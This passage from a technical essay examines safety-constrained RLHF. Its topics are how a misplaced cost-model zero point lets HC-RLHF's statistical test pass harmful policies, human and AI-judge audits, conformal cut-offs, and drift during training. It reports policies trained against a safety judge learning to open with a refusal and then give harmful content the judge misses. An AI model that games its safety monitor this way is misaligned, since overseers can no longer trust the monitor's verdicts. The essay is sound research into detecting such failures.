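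mean(C) + K · SD(C) ≤ b

The mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the policy's recent responses. K depends on the required confidence, the batch size B and the number of test prompts n:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

Here t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.28 for 90% confidence. With B = 128 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 6, the policy needs an average cost of −3 to satisfy a limit of 0. The extra margin is there because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same data, and the version that looks safest may look that way partly by chance.

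In the test, the policy answers the n held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

U = mean(C) + t · SD(C) / √n

The policy passes if U ≤ b. With the same numbers, the second term is 0.12, so if the limit is 0, a policy with an average cost of −0.2 passes and one with an average of −0.1 fails. A policy that breaks the limit has at most a 10% chance of passing any single test. But if a developer tested ten policies that each slightly broke the limit, the chance that at least one passed could reach 65%, even with fresh prompts for every test.

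Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 0, and it never returned a policy that broke the limit. With zero failures in 30 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. All 30 policies passed the test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training works, but it doesn't show that the test catches bad policies.

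They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model, with one run at each limit. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. This is unsurprising because HC-RLHF targets a cost below the stated limit. Safe RLHF might also have passed with a training limit a few points lower. GPT-4o-mini judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 29.

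### Why a misplaced zero passes the test

Every number in the test comes from the cost model. Suppose the model underestimates every cost in the locked-door example by 5, so the burglary instructions get a cost of −3. A policy that always gave those instructions would have an average cost of −3 and a standard deviation of 0. It would pass a limit of 0 at any confidence level, and adding test prompts would not change the result.

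HC-RLHF is exposed to this problem because Chittepu and colleagues train its cost model with the ranking loss alone. They deliberately leave out Safe RLHF's sign loss, and without it the zero point is arbitrary, but they still count responses with positive costs as harmful in their charts. The test doesn't require a cost model trained this way, so a developer could run it with one trained on safety labels.

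The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail, for example if users reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

### Auditing the zero point with fresh labels

To check the zero point, a developer can draw new responses from the finished policy and have raters label them without seeing the costs. These raters should follow the same instructions as the original raters.

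Under Safe RLHF's model, σ(C) is the chance of an unsafe label, so the developer can compare predicted and actual labels at each cost. Here is an invented audit of 1,000 responses:

| Learned cost | Responses | Predicted unsafe | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 600 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| −3 | 200 | 5% | 12% |
| −1 | 120 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 100% |

The model predicts 106 unsafe labels, but raters give 161. Raters split evenly between safe and unsafe at a cost of −1, so the cut-off for single responses should move from 0 to −1. For training, the developer can lower the cost limit by 1.

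A single constant works here because all the costs are too low by the same amount. If the predictions were accurate for recipes but far too low for questions about locks, the developer would need a separate correction for each kind of prompt, or a better cost model. If the raters check only the responses that the cost model marked safe, as in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, they can find harmful responses it missed but not safe responses it marked as harmful.

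The number of labels needed depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose raters find no unsafe responses in a random sample of 300. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 1%. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1%. To establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, the limit suggested earlier for severe harm, raters would have to label about 30,000 responses and find none unsafe.

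### Can AI judges replace the raters?

An AI judge could label 30,000 responses cheaply, but its own threshold may also be wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of harm and the observed rate, of 11 safety classifiers. The classifiers' errors, averaged over seven data sets including *BeaverTails* and the Safe RLHF data, ranged from about 9 to 26 percentage points.

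A judge with a small calibration error can still miss many harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On one human-labelled data set, Jev's calibration error was only 1.4 points, yet it confidently rated 30 of the 267 harmful responses as harmless. It did not confidently rate any harmless response as harmful.

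Lee and colleagues also had two people label 200 responses from policies trained against Jev, including 60 that Jev had confidently passed but a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, had flagged. The final human labels counted only 13.3% of those 60 as harmful, so an audit that relied on Qwen3Guard would have greatly overstated how many harmful responses Jev passed. Across the whole sample, people found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, but two other AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them.

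The human labels were not very reliable either. Agreement between the two raters was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never agreed that a confidently passed response was harmful. Near the threshold, two labels per response are too few to show where raters would split evenly.

### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply one to AI agents that operate phones. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the system carries out the action only if the score is at or below the cut-off. Given n labelled actions and a harm budget α, the method chooses the highest cut-off that satisfies

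(harmful actions at or below the cut-off + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the cut-off may let through at most nine harmful ones. The expected rate of harmful executed actions is then at most 1%, however badly calibrated the scores are.

The same procedure could supply the threshold missing from a cost model trained only on comparisons. The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to every cost changes no decisions, but adding a different constant for each prompt could change them.

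The guarantee's formula limits harmful executed actions to 1% of all proposed actions. This is a little weaker than Feng and colleagues' claim that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the system carried out only half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carried out could be harmful.

A developer can instead limit the share of unsafe actions that get through. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a version that uses only the scores of known unsafe actions. With 199 of them and a limit of 5%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score, and a new unsafe action has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it and getting through. The 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the cut-off from a particular set can let through a larger share.

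A limit on how often harm occurs counts mild and severe harms equally. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the average severity of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Its system samples responses from a 7-billion-parameter model until one has a machine toxicity score below a cut-off. In tests, it kept the average severity of the worst cases within the target, even when the machine scores had a correlation of only 0.57 with the "human" ratings. But those ratings came from another toxicity classifier, so the experiment did not involve real raters, who disagree and whose standards change.

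No cut-off can make a very unsafe policy both safe and talkative. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of responses that a system must withhold:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Here μ is the violation rate before filtering and α is the target rate among the responses that users see. The original Alpaca-7B had a violation rate of 53%, so a target of 1% would mean withholding at least 52.5% of its responses, even with perfect scores.

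These guarantees also require new cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Kotte moved cut-offs between data sets for tasks such as question answering, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Training a policy also changes the distribution of its responses, so a cut-off calibrated on the reference policy's responses is not guaranteed to meet the target error rate for the trained policy.

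### Why the zero point drifts

Constrained training favours responses with low learned costs. Some of these responses are harmless, but others have low costs because the cost model underestimates their harm. Training makes both kinds more common because the learned cost doesn't distinguish between them.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the learned cost C of a response is its true cost plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's responses to a prompt, with variances v and s². If we ignore reward, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(−λC/β), up to a constant. This lowers the average true cost by λv/β and the average error by λs²/β.

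With v = 4, s² = 1 and λ/β = 1, the learned average falls by 5 but the true average falls by only 4. A cost model whose zero point was right for the reference policy now underestimates the average cost by 1. Tightening the limit raises λ and widens the gap. The HC-RLHF test would miss this error too.

The policy may also start to give kinds of responses that weren't in the cost model's training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this problem for reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a network can't represent people's preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit the original policy's responses will generally not be the best for the new policy's responses. Even unlimited comparisons of the original policy's responses wouldn't fix this. The argument should also apply to cost models, since they use the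 same kind of network and ranking loss.

### Drift in trained policies

Lee and colleagues measured something close to this drift in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained policies against a safety judge and used other judges to look for harm that it missed. The table gives one run of each kind on Llama-3.1-8B. "Passed harm" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that the second judge calls harmful but the training judge confidently passes:

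| Training judge and reward | Second judge | Passed harm, early → late | Share of all harm that passes, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | Qwen3Guard | 1.5% → 0.5% | 14% → 18% |
| Jev, yes or no | Qwen3Guard | 2.4% → 3.9% | 14% → 24% |
| WildGuard, probability | Qwen3Guard | 0.3% → 0.2% | 3% → 55% |
| WildGuard, probability | gpt-oss-120b | 1.0% → 2.0% | 10% → 66% |

Training with Jev's probability as the reward reduced the harm that Jev could detect faster than it reduced passed harm, but passed harm still fell in all 11 runs, according to Qwen3Guard. This is fairly reassuring, because the policies became safer even though the judge was imperfect.

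The results with WildGuard are more worrying. Passed harm, measured with gpt-oss-120b, doubled in this run and rose by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount in a second one. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal but then gave the harmful content. Qwen3Guard also missed most of them, so an audit using only that classifier would have found no problem.

Converting Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward at a 50% threshold also increased passed harm in both runs. Lee and colleagues found that all eight responses to a harmful prompt received the same reward 92% of the time, which gave the policy nothing to learn from in those cases. These policies still did better than the original model on HarmBench, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the increase in passed harm.

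This is indirect evidence about cost models, because the experiments had no cost limit or Lagrange multiplier. The human audit also covered only policies trained on Jev's probabilities, and only near the end of training, so it can't confirm the increases that the AI judges found in the other runs.

### Updating the threshold during training

The most direct remedy is to label the new policy's responses and retrain the cost model. Dai and colleagues did this between rounds of Safe RLHF, and Li and colleagues collected extra labels while their simulated robots trained. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that policies exploited reward-model errors less with repeated retraining, but the gains began to level off after three rounds.

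Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the new policy is likely to produce. They tested this on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The reward model scored the trained model's summaries above reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for ordinary training. But the method also updates the reference policy between rounds, and that change alone achieved 67.5%. To keep training stable, the method flattens the weights so strongly that a pair the new policy is a million times more likely to produce counts only about 1% more. I doubt that such mild reweighting could correct a badly misplaced zero point.

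*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safety margin from new human labels at every training step instead of learning a cost model. Several people judge whether each of the current policy's responses is acceptable, and the method converts the share p who say yes into a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). It averages these margins, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and takes smaller steps as the policy approaches the limit. With high probability, every policy it runs during training stays within the limit on average.

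There is no frozen cost model to exploit, so this kind of drift can't occur. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy, a correct model of how people's verdicts depend on harm, and a huge number of human judgments. In the proof, halving the permitted error multiplies that number by at least 128, and part of the total grows with the fifth power of the number of policy parameters. The guarantee therefore can't be applied to a language model with billions of parameters, although the method stayed within its limits in a small language-model experiment.
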